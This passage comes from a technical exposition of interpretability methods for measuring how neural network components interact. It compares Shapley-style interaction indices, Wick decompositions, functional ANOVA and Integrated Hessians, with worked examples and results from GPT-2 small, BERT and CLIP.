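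The ReLU function in the next column again has a mixed derivative of zero everywhere off the crease $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, but the middle expression in the proof still works because it uses only slopes. The slope in $x_2$ is 1 with component 1 on and 0 with it off, so the average difference is 1.

The last column, which is the earlier log-odds example, has the opposite error. The local coefficient is −0.32, but positive and negative regions of the square cancel.

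### Larger groups and their backgrounds

With more than two components, we also have to decide what the others are doing. Write $F(T)$ for the metric when exactly the components in the set $T$ are on. For a group $S$ and a set $T$ of other components that stay on, the finite interaction is

$$D_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, F(T \cup L),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$. The sum runs over all $2^{|S|}$ ways of switching the group's members on and off. For a triple, it equals the interaction of two members with the third on, minus their interaction with the third off. Integrating once per switch shows that it is also the average of the group's mixed derivative over a cube.

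The set $T$ is the background. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so each pair has 142 others and $2^{142}$ possible backgrounds, and the pair's interaction may be different in each. Most experiments leave all the other heads on. Measuring every pair this way takes 10,441 runs per prompt: one with the model intact, 144 with one head ablated and 10,296 with two.

Ablating a large group in one go is much cheaper, but it merges many interactions into one number. Starting from the intact model, the joint effect of switching off a set $S$ is

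$$F(\text{all of } S \text{ off}) - F(\text{intact}) = \sum_{\substack{L \subseteq S \\ L \neq \varnothing}} (-1)^{|L|}\, D_L,$$

with everything outside $L$ on in each $D_L$. The single-component terms add up to the additive prediction, and all the rest is interaction. When eleven name-moving and backup heads in GPT-2 small did 1.9 times as much damage together as separately, the excess was a sum of 2,036 interaction terms, only 55 of them for pairs. An excess of zero wouldn't prove that the heads act independently, because the terms can cancel.

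### The multilinear extension

On/off experiments leave $F$ undetermined at intermediate settings, so we are free to fill those in conveniently. The multilinear extension is the only function that matches every on/off measurement and is linear in each switch separately:

$$\tilde F(x) = \sum_{T} F(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i \prod_{i \notin T} (1 - x_i).$$

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, interpret $\tilde F(x)$ as the expected value of the metric when we switch each component on independently with probability $x_i$. Under this interpretation, an $x_i$ of 0.5 means that component $i$ is equally likely to be fully active or fully replaced, not that it is a half-strength mixture of the two.

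For the tanh example, the extension is approximately $0.995x_1 + 0.995x_2 - 0.990x_1x_2$. Its mixed derivative is −0.99 everywhere, so the plateau no longer hides the interaction. In general, a function that is linear in a switch has a slope equal to the difference between on and off. Applying this once for each member of $S$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^{|S|} \tilde F}{\prod_{j \in S} \partial x_j}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_S(T)\big],$$

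where $T$ is a random background that contains each outside component $j$ with probability $x_j$. Choosing a reference point for $\tilde F$ therefore amounts to choosing which backgrounds to average over.

### Standard indices as choices of reference point

Most interaction indices come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's earnings among its players. Here the players are components and the earnings are the output metric. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Neuron Shapley, treated neurons and filters as players, though it scores them one at a time. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) collects the formulas that express the main interaction indices as derivatives of the multilinear extension.

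The Möbius coefficient, also called the Harsanyi dividend, is the mixed derivative at the empty background, where every component is ablated. Multiplying out $\tilde F$ into an ordinary polynomial gives the same coefficients, so a full set of them reproduces every on/off measurement. But in GPT-2 small, a pair's Möbius coefficient is computed from networks with at most two working heads, which are far from normal operation.

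The corresponding coefficient at the intact model is computed with everything else on. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, call the two versions the inclusion value and the removal value. The removal value equals the group's Möbius coefficient plus those of all larger groups that contain it, so a pair can get a high score because it belongs to an important triple. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive an "Or" index from a Fourier transform of $F$. This index equals the removal value with its sign reversed for groups of even size.

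The Banzhaf interaction index takes the derivative at the centre, where every $x_i$ is ½, so all backgrounds count equally. With 142 other heads, about 95% of backgrounds have between 59 and 83 of those heads on. The index therefore describes a network with roughly half its attention heads removed.

The last three indices average along the diagonal from all-off to all-on:

$$\int_0^1 w(t)\, \frac{\partial^2 \tilde F}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2}(t,\dots,t)\, dt .$$

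The Shapley interaction index uses $w(t) = 1$, which gives equal total weight to backgrounds of every size. When pairs are the largest groups scored, the Shapley–Taylor index uses $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ and Faith-Shap uses $w(t) = 6t(1-t)$.

For $F = x_1x_2x_3$, the mixed derivative with respect to the first two switches is $x_3$, which equals $t$ on the diagonal. The pair's Shapley–Taylor score is therefore $\int_0^1 2(1-t)\,t\,dt = \tfrac13$. The table also lists scores for $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and for a metric that is 1 when at least one of three components is on.

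| Index for the pair {1, 2} | Reference point | All three needed | All four needed | Any one of three suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | all ablated | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Removal value | all intact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | centre | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Shapley interaction | diagonal, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | diagonal, weighted towards ablated | 1/3 | 1/6 | −2/3 |
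| Faith-Shap | diagonal, weighted towards the middle | 1/2 | 3/10 | −1/2 |

In the last column, ablating two of three redundant components from the intact model changes nothing, so the removal value is 0 for every pair. The Möbius coefficient is nonzero for these pairs, but it is 0 for pairs that interact only when a third component is present. The averaged indices are nonzero in both cases, but their averages include backgrounds that never occur when the network runs normally.

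For a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the Shapley interaction index gives the intact background 1/143 of the weight, Faith-Shap gives it 1/3,480 and Shapley–Taylor gives it 1/10,296. Shapley–Taylor gives the fully ablated background 1/72, which is 143 times as much as it gives the intact one. In applications to input words, the equivalent of the fully ablated background is a blank text, which is at least a natural baseline. There is less reason to give the largest weight to a network with all its attention heads disabled.

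Averaging can also erase an interaction completely. Take a metric that is 1 when at least two of three components are on. The interaction between the first two is +1 when the third is off, because both are needed, and −1 when the third is on, because either suffices. The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, which is the correct average of +1 and −1, although Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it a flaw because the function seems to be all about interaction. Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3 only because it gives more weight to backgrounds in which the third component is off. Both indices hide the change of sign, so it is better to report the +1 and −1 separately. If one number is necessary, Enouen and Liu describe a method called Archipelago that averages the squares of the inclusion and removal values. It gives 1 for this pair but loses the sign.

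### The axioms behind Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

Game theorists usually justify an index by listing properties it should have and proving that no other index has them all. Shapley–Taylor takes a maximum group size $k$ and scores every group up to that size. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that it is the only index with these five properties:

- **Linearity.** The scores for a sum of two metrics are the sums of their scores, and multiplying a metric by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant.
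- **Dummy.** A component that always adds the same amount, whatever the others do, gets that amount as its own score and zero for every interaction.
- **Symmetry.** Relabelling the components relabels the scores and changes nothing else.
- **Efficiency.** All the scores together sum to $F(\text{all on}) - F(\text{all off})$.
- **Interaction distribution.** Suppose the metric is a constant $c$ when every member of a set $T$ is on, and 0 otherwise. Then a group that is strictly contained in $T$ and has fewer than $k$ members scores zero.

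The last property excludes higher-order interactions from the scores of groups smaller than $k$ and includes them in the scores of groups of size exactly $k$. With $k = 2$, each single component's score is the effect of restoring it alone to the fully ablated network, and the pair scores account for everything else.

The older Shapley interaction index lacks efficiency. It instead satisfies a recursive rule, under which the interaction of two components is the first one's Shapley value with the second always on, minus its value with the second always off. (The Shapley value of a component is its average contribution when components are added in random order.) For $F = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, this index gives each pair $c/2$, for a total of $3c/2$, although the product term contributes only $c$ to the metric. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair $c/3$, for a total of $c$. The difference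 matters if the scores are supposed to divide up the output, but much less if the goal is only to learn how a pair behaves across different backgrounds.

Faith-Shap keeps linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency, and replaces interaction distribution with a requirement of good fit. It chooses the scores $\mathcal{E}_L$ that minimise

$$\sum_{T} \mu(T)\Big(F(T) - \sum_{L \subseteq T,\; |L| \le k} \mathcal{E}_L\Big)^2 .$$

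The inner sum predicts the metric for the setting $T$ from all the scored groups inside it, and $\mu(T)$ is the weight of that setting. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one choice of weights makes the fitted scores satisfy all four axioms. The weights are infinite for the all-on and all-off settings, which forces exact predictions there, and elsewhere they are proportional to

$$\mu(T) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|T|}\,|T|\,(n-|T|)} .$$

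The product $x_1x_2x_3$ with $k = 2$ illustrates the tradeoff between the two indices. Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to each component and 1/3 to each pair, so it predicts a metric of 1/3 with two components on, when the true value is 0. Faith-Shap gives −1/6 to each component and 1/2 to each pair, so it predicts −1/6 with one component on and 1/6 with two. Over the six settings with one or two components on, which have equal weight here, Faith-Shap's total squared error is 1/6, half of Shapley–Taylor's. But Faith-Shap gives negative scores to components that never lower the metric. Faith-Shap is preferable for predicting ablations from a short list of scores, and Shapley–Taylor for reading a single component's score as its effect in isolation.

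The indices can even disagree about the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues consider 11 players who earn nothing unless at least two take part. Above that threshold each player adds 1, and each pair of participants costs 0.1 through friction. They argue that a sensible pair score is close to −0.1, and the results are:

| Index | Score of each player | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.51 | −0.113 |
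| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | +0.1 |

The indices disagree because they weight the backgrounds differently. A pair's interaction is +1.9 when no other player is present, because the two players cross the threshold together. It is −1.1 with one other player present and −0.1 with two or more. The more weight an index gives to nearly empty backgrounds, the more the threshold dominates its value. A network may have such a threshold if it stops functioning once too many components are off. The sign of an averaged index could then mostly reflect how the network breaks down rather than how it normally works.

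Least squares also connects these indices to the earlier Taylor expansions. The Banzhaf index of a group $S$ is the coefficient of its product term in the best polynomial approximation to $F$ that uses groups no larger than $S$ and weights every on/off setting equally. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2009) extends this to functions defined at fractional settings as well. For smooth functions, the extended index is an average of the mixed derivative over the whole cube, with a weight of $6x_i(1-x_i)$ for each switch in the group. The fitted polynomial therefore matches averaged mixed derivatives, whereas a Taylor polynomial matches derivatives at one point. For $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, the index is 1.2 and the finite interaction is 1. The index is larger because the crease runs through the middle of the square, where the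 weights are highest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* discusses another continuous counterpart, Integrated Hessians, which integrates second derivatives along a path.

### Estimating the indices

Computing the exact average over backgrounds requires evaluating the metric at all $2^n$ settings, so in practice researchers estimate it by sampling. For Shapley–Taylor pairs, they put the components in a random order. For each pair, they switch on only the components that come before both members and measure the pair's finite interaction against that background. The mean over many random orders converges to the index.

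Faith-Shap can estimate the scores for all pairs from one set of random ablations, because a single regression fits them together. Tsai and colleagues tested this on a BERT model that judged 15-word movie reviews, treating the words as players. Faith-Shap needed 887 model evaluations to bring the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, while Shapley–Taylor needed 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index needed 3,960. The comparison also depends on the estimation methods, because Faith-Shap's regression included a penalty that favours sparse solutions, while the other two indices were estimated from random orderings.

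The scores picked up interactions that make sense to a reader. In a review that said "Never forgot", each word alone pushed the model towards a negative prediction, but the pair had a strongly positive interaction of 0.818. Fifteen words have only 32,768 combinations of on/off settings, so Tsai and colleagues could check every estimate against the exact value. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have too many combinations for such a check.

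### A distribution as the reference

The indices above assume one fixed replacement per component, but under resample ablation a component has one possible "off" state for each input in the dataset. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) uses the whole distribution as the reference.

Let $f(x,y)$ be the metric as a function of two components' activations, and let $X$ and $Y$ be their random values over the dataset. The average $\mathbb{E}_{X,Y} f$ takes both activations from the same input, while $\mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f$ takes them from two inputs drawn independently. The generalized Wick product measures the interaction at one particular input:

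$$\omega(x,y) = f(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_Y f(x,Y) - \mathbb{E}_X f(X,y) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f - \mathbb{E}_{X,Y} f .$$

This is the part of $f(x,y)$ that is left after subtracting the overall mean and the contribution of each activation taken alone. If $f = xy$, it becomes

$$\omega(x,y) = (x - \mu_X)(y - \mu_Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the means. The covariance, $\mathbb{E}[XY] - \mu_X\mu_Y$, is positive if the two activations tend to be high on the same inputs. The interaction at one input is thus how far the two activations depart from their means together, compared with how far they usually do.

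A second quantity, the generalized cumulant, measures the interaction on average:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y} f - \mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f .$$

For $f = xy$ this is the covariance. If we replace each component's value with one from a separate random input and average over the draws, the finite interaction at $(x,y)$ is $\omega(x,y) + K$. If both replacements come from the same random input, it is $\omega(x,y) + 2K$. Papers that use resample ablation should therefore state whether the components share a source input.

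For example, suppose each activation is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and the two agree on 90% of inputs. Then both means are 0.5 and the covariance is 0.2.

| $x$ | $y$ | Share of inputs | Finite interaction, independent replacements | $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | +0.25 | +0.05 |
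| average | | | +0.20 | 0 |

At the input (1, 1), the metric of 1 splits into a mean of 0.45, a contribution of 0.25 from each activation, and an interaction of 0.05. The interaction is small because the two components are usually on together. Its magnitude is much larger on the rare inputs where only one is on.

Now suppose the two activations are independent. The network still multiplies them, and the finite interaction is still +0.25 or −0.25 at every input, but these values cancel, so $K$ is 0. An average interaction of zero therefore doesn't show that two components act separately. A non-zero $K$ does show that $f$ isn't additive, but the size of $K$ depends on the correlations in the dataset as well as on the network.

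Larger groups need more terms. The decomposition at one input has one term for each subset of the components. The decomposition of the average has one for each way to partition them into blocks, where a block takes all its activations from one input. Three components have five partitions, and the term for the whole triple is

$$\mathbb{E}_{XYZ} f - \mathbb{E}_{X|YZ} f - \mathbb{E}_{Y|XZ} f - \mathbb{E}_{Z|XY} f + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{X|Y|Z} f ,$$

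where vertical bars separate activations from independently drawn inputs. Each average can come from sampling, so the method needs no gradients.

These formulas treat the components as separate inputs to the rest of the network, which fails if one component feeds the other. MacLeod and colleagues handle this by rewriting the network as a tree in which every path gets its own copy of the input, so that resampling one path does not disturb another. In a companion post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris argue that the original study of the IOI task in effect measured something like $K$ for name-moving heads and their backups and found it large, although the study resampled one group and knocked out the other. They also suggest using $\omega$ to detect unusual behaviour in a deployed model, because an interaction that never occurred on well-checked data might be a warning sign, but they report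 no test of this idea.

### The link to functional ANOVA

Statisticians have long used a similar decomposition called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits a function into a mean, an effect for each variable, an interaction for each pair and so on, relative to a distribution of the variables. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, apply it to the input features of neural networks and define the interaction of a pair as

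$$g(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x, y] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid y] + \mathbb{E}[f] .$$

This has the form of a finite interaction in which "off" means averaging over a variable. If the variables are independent, $K$ is zero, and $g$, $\omega$ and the average finite interaction are equal.

They differ when the variables are correlated, because $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x]$ averages over the values of $Y$ that occur together with $x$, while $\mathbb{E}_Y f(x,Y)$ averages over all values of $Y$. In the 90% example, the interaction at the input (1, 1) is +0.25 by average finite interaction, +0.05 by the Wick product and −0.35 by the conditional formula. The conditional score is negative even though the network needs both components to be on. Once one component is known to be on, the other is 90% likely to be on too, so observing it adds little information.

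Enouen and Liu describe a long-running dispute over whether averages for input features should use conditional or independent draws. They lean towards conditional draws, because independent ones can create combinations that never occurred in training, where the model's behaviour may be meaningless. The same concern applies to ablation, but ablation replaces one activation without changing the other to match, so it measures the version with independent draws. The conditional version measures what the activations reveal about the output, not how the network computes it.

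Correlation also undermines the usual summary of a functional ANOVA, which attributes a percentage of the metric's variance to single effects, pairs and larger groups. Those percentages add up to 100 only if the variables are independent, and Enouen and Liu report that there is no consensus on how to extend them to correlated variables. The percentages are well defined when an experimenter switches components on and off at random, because the switches are then independent, but not for the natural activations of a trained network, which are often correlated.

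## Second derivatives integrated along a path

A mixed derivative at the intact model describes only that point, so it can miss an interaction that appears under complete ablation. Researchers can instead average derivatives along a path from the ablated network to the intact one. This takes the whole path into account without requiring a separate run for every combination of components.

### Integrated Gradients

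*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the first-order version, Integrated Gradients, to score input features such as pixels. The method starts from a baseline, which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes as an uninformative input with near-zero output, such as a black image. It then moves all the features together in a straight line to their actual values. A feature's score is the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line, multiplied by the feature's change in value.

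For switches, the natural baseline is 0, with every component replaced. The score of component $i$ at the setting $x$ is

$$A_iF(x) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(s\,x)\,ds .$$

In the intact model, $x_i = 1$, so the score is the average slope. The scores of all the components sum to $F(\text{all on}) - F(\text{all off})$, a property called completeness (efficiency, in game theory). It holds because the slopes at each point add up to the rate at which $F$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

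Attribution patching gives both components scores near zero in the earlier example, $\tanh(3(x_1+x_2))$. Integrated Gradients gives each of them 0.5, because the line from (0,0) passes through the region where the metric rises.

Any path between the two endpoints preserves completeness, but the division of credit depends on the path. For $F = x_1x_2$, the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) gives each component ½. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 before raising $x_2$ gives component 1 a credit of 0 and component 2 a credit of 1. The straight line treats interchangeable components alike, which other paths may not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that path methods, including the straight line, may be undefined for ReLU and max functions. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, every point on the line from (0,0) to (1,1) has $x_1 = x_2$, where neither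 partial derivative exists.

### Integrated Hessians

The score $A_iF(x)$ is itself a function of $x$, so we can apply the same operation to it. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee do this in *Explaining Explanations* to measure how much $j$ contributes to the score of $i$, and call the method Integrated Hessians. Differentiating $A_iF$ with respect to $x_j$ brings out a factor of $s$, because moving the endpoint moves a point at fraction $s$ of the line only $s$ times as far. Integrating again gives, for $i \neq j$,

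$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = x_i x_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\; I_{\{i,j\}}(st\,x)\,ds\,dt ,$$

where $I_{\{i,j\}}(st\,x)$ is the pair's interaction coefficient at the point $st\,x$ on the line.

The diagonal term has an extra part, because the factor $x_i$ in front of $A_iF$ also depends on $x_i$:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = x_i \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \left[\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(st\,x) + st\,x_i\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2}(st\,x)\right] ds\,dt .$$

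Completeness now holds at two levels. The terms $\Gamma_{i1}, \Gamma_{i2}, \dots$ sum to component $i$'s Integrated Gradients score, and all the terms sum to the total change in the metric. Each pair of components appears twice, as $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$, with equal values.

The integrand depends on $s$ and $t$ only through their product $u = st$. At the intact model, the off-diagonal formula therefore reduces to a single integral along the diagonal:

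$$\Gamma_{ij} = \int_0^1 (-u\ln u)\; I_{\{i,j\}}(u,\dots,u)\,du .$$

The weight $-u \ln u$ is zero at both ends of the path and peaks at $u = 0.37$, so the intact model has no weight in the result. Most of the result comes from partly ablated networks. In the tanh example, the pair's two terms total −0.81, which is much closer to the finite interaction of −0.99 than the local coefficient was.

*Explaining Explanations* gives a similar example with a network that computes exclusive-or, meaning its output is high when exactly one of two features is on. Switching both on from a baseline with both off leaves the output unchanged, and Integrated Gradients scores each feature zero. Integrated Hessians assigns +5.48 to each diagonal term and −5.48 to each off-diagonal term, which sum to zero for each feature. The ordinary Hessian at that input is zero because the output is flat there.

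ReLU networks need smoothing before their second derivatives are integrated. For $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, a direct calculation misses the curvature at the crease and retains only the first-order part of the diagonal terms. The scores then sum to 0.31, although the metric changes by 1. Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, $\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, turns the crease into a narrow band of high curvature. As $\beta$ grows, the scores approach 0.33 for each component and 0.35 for the pair, which sum to 1. Checking completeness, that is, whether the scores sum to the change in the metric, can therefore catch missed curvature.

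A sharper SoftPlus also requires more sample points for some to fall within the band. For a one-layer network with $d$ inputs, Janizek and his coauthors prove that the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows no faster than $d\beta^2/\varepsilon$. On their own problems, fewer than 300 points were enough, and they often needed only about 50.

They tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with 10 variables, where the correct output was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions. They used each method to rank the interactions, scrambled the top-ranked ones in the training labels with noise, and retrained the network. A better ranking makes the error grow faster. Integrated Hessians outperformed the Hessian at the input and the other heuristic methods on all five kinds of interaction, and matched the Shapley interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices. It also needed much less computation than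 those indices, whose sampled estimates would have taken about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. This is good evidence that the method ranks pairs well, but the benchmark doesn't test the diagonal terms.

### Who gets credit for a product

The diagonal terms are harder to interpret. For $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0,0) and endpoint (1,1), the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so $\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = \int\!\!\int st\,ds\,dt = \tfrac14$. The second derivative in $x_1$ alone is zero, but the diagonal term $\Gamma_{11}$ also includes the integral of the slope in $x_1$. That slope is $st$ at the point $(st, st)$, so $\Gamma_{11}$ is also ¼.

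| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Component 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Half of the product goes to the components separately, although switching on either one alone doesn't change the output. *Explaining Explanations* calls $\Gamma_{ii}$ the main effect of $i$, but $\Gamma_{ii}$ differs from the change that component $i$ produces by itself, which is zero here.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive the rule for any product of powers. If variable $i$ has exponent $m_i$ and the exponents sum to $M$, Integrated Gradients gives variable $i$ a share $m_i/M$. Integrated Hessians gives $m_i^2/M^2$ to its diagonal term and $2m_im_j/M^2$ to each pair. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, Integrated Hessians therefore assigns 98% of the metric to component 1 alone and 2% to the pair, even though component 1 has no effect when component 2 is off.

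Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object that this breaks what they call the baseline test. A variable at its baseline counts as absent, so if a function is zero whenever either of two variables is absent, the pair should get all the credit. Shapley–Taylor passes this test. They also construct two gradient-based methods that pass it:

- **Augmented Integrated Hessians** measures the single and pairwise effects directly from on/off settings near the baseline, subtracts them from $F$, and applies Integrated Hessians only to the remainder.
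- **Sum of Powers** also gives single and pairwise effects to their own groups, but divides larger products among pairs only, in proportion to their exponents.

The main argument for the original method, Integrated Hessians, is its link to first-order scores, since each row of its matrix explains one component's Integrated Gradients score. Shapley–Taylor has a similar link to Shapley values. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove that a component's own Shapley–Taylor score plus half the sum of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. *Explaining Explanations* describes Shapley–Taylor as lacking such a link, and calls the choice between the two methods subjective. The remaining advantages of Integrated Hessians are that it needs less computation and is sensitive to the shape of the response between the endpoints.

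Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best for every purpose. The leak into the diagonal may matter little for ranking pairs. A researcher who wants to know what a component does by itself should instead restore only that component to the ablated network, which takes one extra run.

### Attribution as an operator

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, generalise the construction by treating $A_i$ as an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. The second-order score is $A_iA_jF$, just as a second derivative comes from differentiating twice. The operators are linear, and their order makes no difference. Summing over one index recovers the scores of the order below:

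$$\sum_j A_iA_jF = A_iF, \qquad \sum_k A_iA_jA_kF = A_iA_jF .$$

If $F$ is a sum of functions of single variables, every mixed score is zero, and applying $A_i$ twice gives the same result as applying it once.

The leak occurs because applying $A_i$ to a product of powers only multiplies it by $m_i/M$, so each application divides the same product again. At third order, each of the 27 ordered triples of indices receives 1/27 of $x_1x_2x_3$. Only six of these contain all three components, so the triple receives 6/27, or 22%, of a metric that is zero unless all three are on. The pairs receive 67% and the single components 11%. For $x_1x_2$, the third-order scores give the pair ¾ instead of ½, because only $A_1A_1A_1$ and $A_2A_2A_2$ assign credit to one component alone.

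Terms such as $A_1A_1A_2F$ and $A_1A_2A_2F$ involve the same two components, and Butler and colleagues suggest adding them together for display, since the difference between them has no obvious meaning. They tested third-order scores on a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, fitted to 500 noisy samples of

$$3x_1x_2x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_5x_6 + x_6x_7x_8 .$$

The scores recovered the expected groups. However, the reference values came from applying the same operators to the true function, so the test checks the fitted model and the numerical integration, but not whether the operators divide credit sensibly.

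### Meta-attributions

Baniecki and colleagues trace the leak to the second application of the method, which moves $x_i$ and $x_j$ together and so mixes $i$'s individual effect with its interactions. They propose keeping component $i$ on while the others vary. Let $\phi_i(S)$ be the score that some first-order method gives to $i$ when only the components in $S$ are on. The procedure has three steps:

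1. Compute $\phi_i(\{i\})$, the score of $i$ with everything else off. This is its individual effect.
2. Treat the other components as players in a game whose payoff is $\phi_i$, with $i$ always on.
3. Take each player's Shapley value in that game. The value for $j$, written $\varphi_{j\to i}$, measures how much $j$ changes the score of $i$.

The individual effect and the values $\varphi_{j\to i}$ sum to $i$'s original score, regardless of which first-order method produced that score. With only two components, $\varphi_{2\to1}$ is component 1's score when both are on minus its score when component 2 is off.

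The table gives the results for $F = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at (1,1), where component 1 alone contributes 1 and the interaction contributes 1.

| Method | 1 alone | 2 alone | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 10/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2 |
| Meta-attribution of Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Meta-attribution of Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
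| Meta-attribution of slope × distance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

All three meta-attributions separate the individual effects correctly. The last row sums to 4 because slope times distance, which attribution patching uses, doesn't satisfy completeness. Baniecki and colleagues also prove that adding the two directions gives Shapley–Taylor if the first-order method is the Shapley value, and Sum of Powers if it is Integrated Gradients.

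With Integrated Gradients, 1 → 2 is larger than 2 → 1 only because $x_2$ has the larger exponent and so a larger first-order score to explain. With Shapley values the difference disappears, although $F$ is the same, so an asymmetry of this kind isn't evidence that one component sends information to the other.

Meta-attributions also have the weaknesses of the method they start from. In the tanh example, the slope in $x_1$ is 0.00007 in the intact model and 0.03 with component 2 off. The meta-attribution of the slope is therefore about −0.03, still far from the finite interaction of −0.99.

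The main quantitative test used models that match images with text. Baniecki and colleagues combined four labelled images in a grid and measured the share of each explanation's interaction score that linked a word to the right image. With all four objects named, their meta-attributions scored 0.90 on the model CLIP, while attention maps scored 0.25, which is chance. A first-order map can't separate the words, so the fairer comparison is with exCLIP, an existing second-order method, which scored 0.86. On the larger MetaCLIP-2, meta-attributions and exCLIP both scored 0.86. The evidence for language models is more limited because it comes from a small set of chosen prompts.

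### H-Sets

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives only to find groups of interacting pixels, and scores the groups by another method. An existing segmentation model first divides the image into regions. Within a region, the search starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score and computes its mixed derivatives with other pixels. Pixels whose derivatives exceed a threshold join the group, and the search continues from the strongest of them until the group reaches a size limit, which is 2,000 features for the ImageNet photographs. Each explanation contains five groups.

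To score a group, the method takes the slope of the output in the direction that changes the group's pixels together, and averages the slope's absolute value along the line from the baseline to the image. It then adds up these scores for randomly sampled subsets of the group. The result measures the group's total contribution, which includes the effects of single pixels as well as their interaction.

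Mehrotra and colleagues cite saturation as their reason for not using the Hessian as a score. But saturation also affects the search, because a pair on a plateau has a mixed derivative near zero and is never added to a group. The threshold also admits only positive derivatives, which excludes pairs whose members duplicate each other.

H-Sets was compared with five other methods on four image classifiers and two datasets. Faithfulness was measured by replacing the pixels ranked most important and recording how far accuracy fell. H-Sets scored highest in all eight settings, though often by a small margin. On ImageNet with DenseNet, for example, it scored 0.38 and the next best method scored 0.35. Its maps were also the most concentrated, or tied for most concentrated, in six of the eight settings.

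The ablations leave some doubt about how much the Hessian contributes. Changing its threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 kept faithfulness between 0.37 and 0.41 on one model. On another model, starting from random pixels instead of those chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered faithfulness from 0.65 to 0.50. Much of the advantage may therefore come from Integrated Gradients, which is a first-order method.

### From inputs to internal activations

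Most published tests of these methods use words, pixels and other inputs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the first-order method to internal neurons, and researchers have used Integrated Hessians as a baseline for correcting patching estimates in language models. The same formulas apply to switches, but the baseline and the path have different meanings.

The baseline becomes the set of replacement activations. If these come from a second prompt, the scores divide up the difference in output between the intact network and one that runs partly on that prompt's activations. A component at its baseline is then still active, but on different content, which weakens the argument that the baseline represents its absence.

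*Explaining Explanations* describes a variant called Expected Hessians, which averages over many baselines to avoid depending on a single arbitrary one. On simulated data with multiplicative interactions, averaging over baselines drawn from the training set identified interactions better than using any single baseline or drawing each feature independently. For components, the equivalent is to take all the replacements from one randomly chosen prompt and average the results over prompts.

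The straight path may also leave the range of activations that the network normally produces. Suppose a head's normal and replacement activations are perpendicular and both have length 1. Halfway between them, the mixture has length 0.71 and points in a direction that may never occur on real text. Integrated Hessians puts 92% of its weight on mixtures between 10% and 90% of the way along the path, so its scores could reflect how the network responds to unfamiliar activations, even if both endpoints are ordinary.

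Moving every component at once makes this worse, because later components receive mixtures from all the earlier ones. A researcher studying one pair can leave the rest of the network on and move only that pair's two switches. The pair's four terms then sum to the effect of restoring both components to an otherwise intact network. The path is still artificial, but the researcher can check this sum with an ordinary joint ablation.

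## Redundancy, gating and one component feeding another

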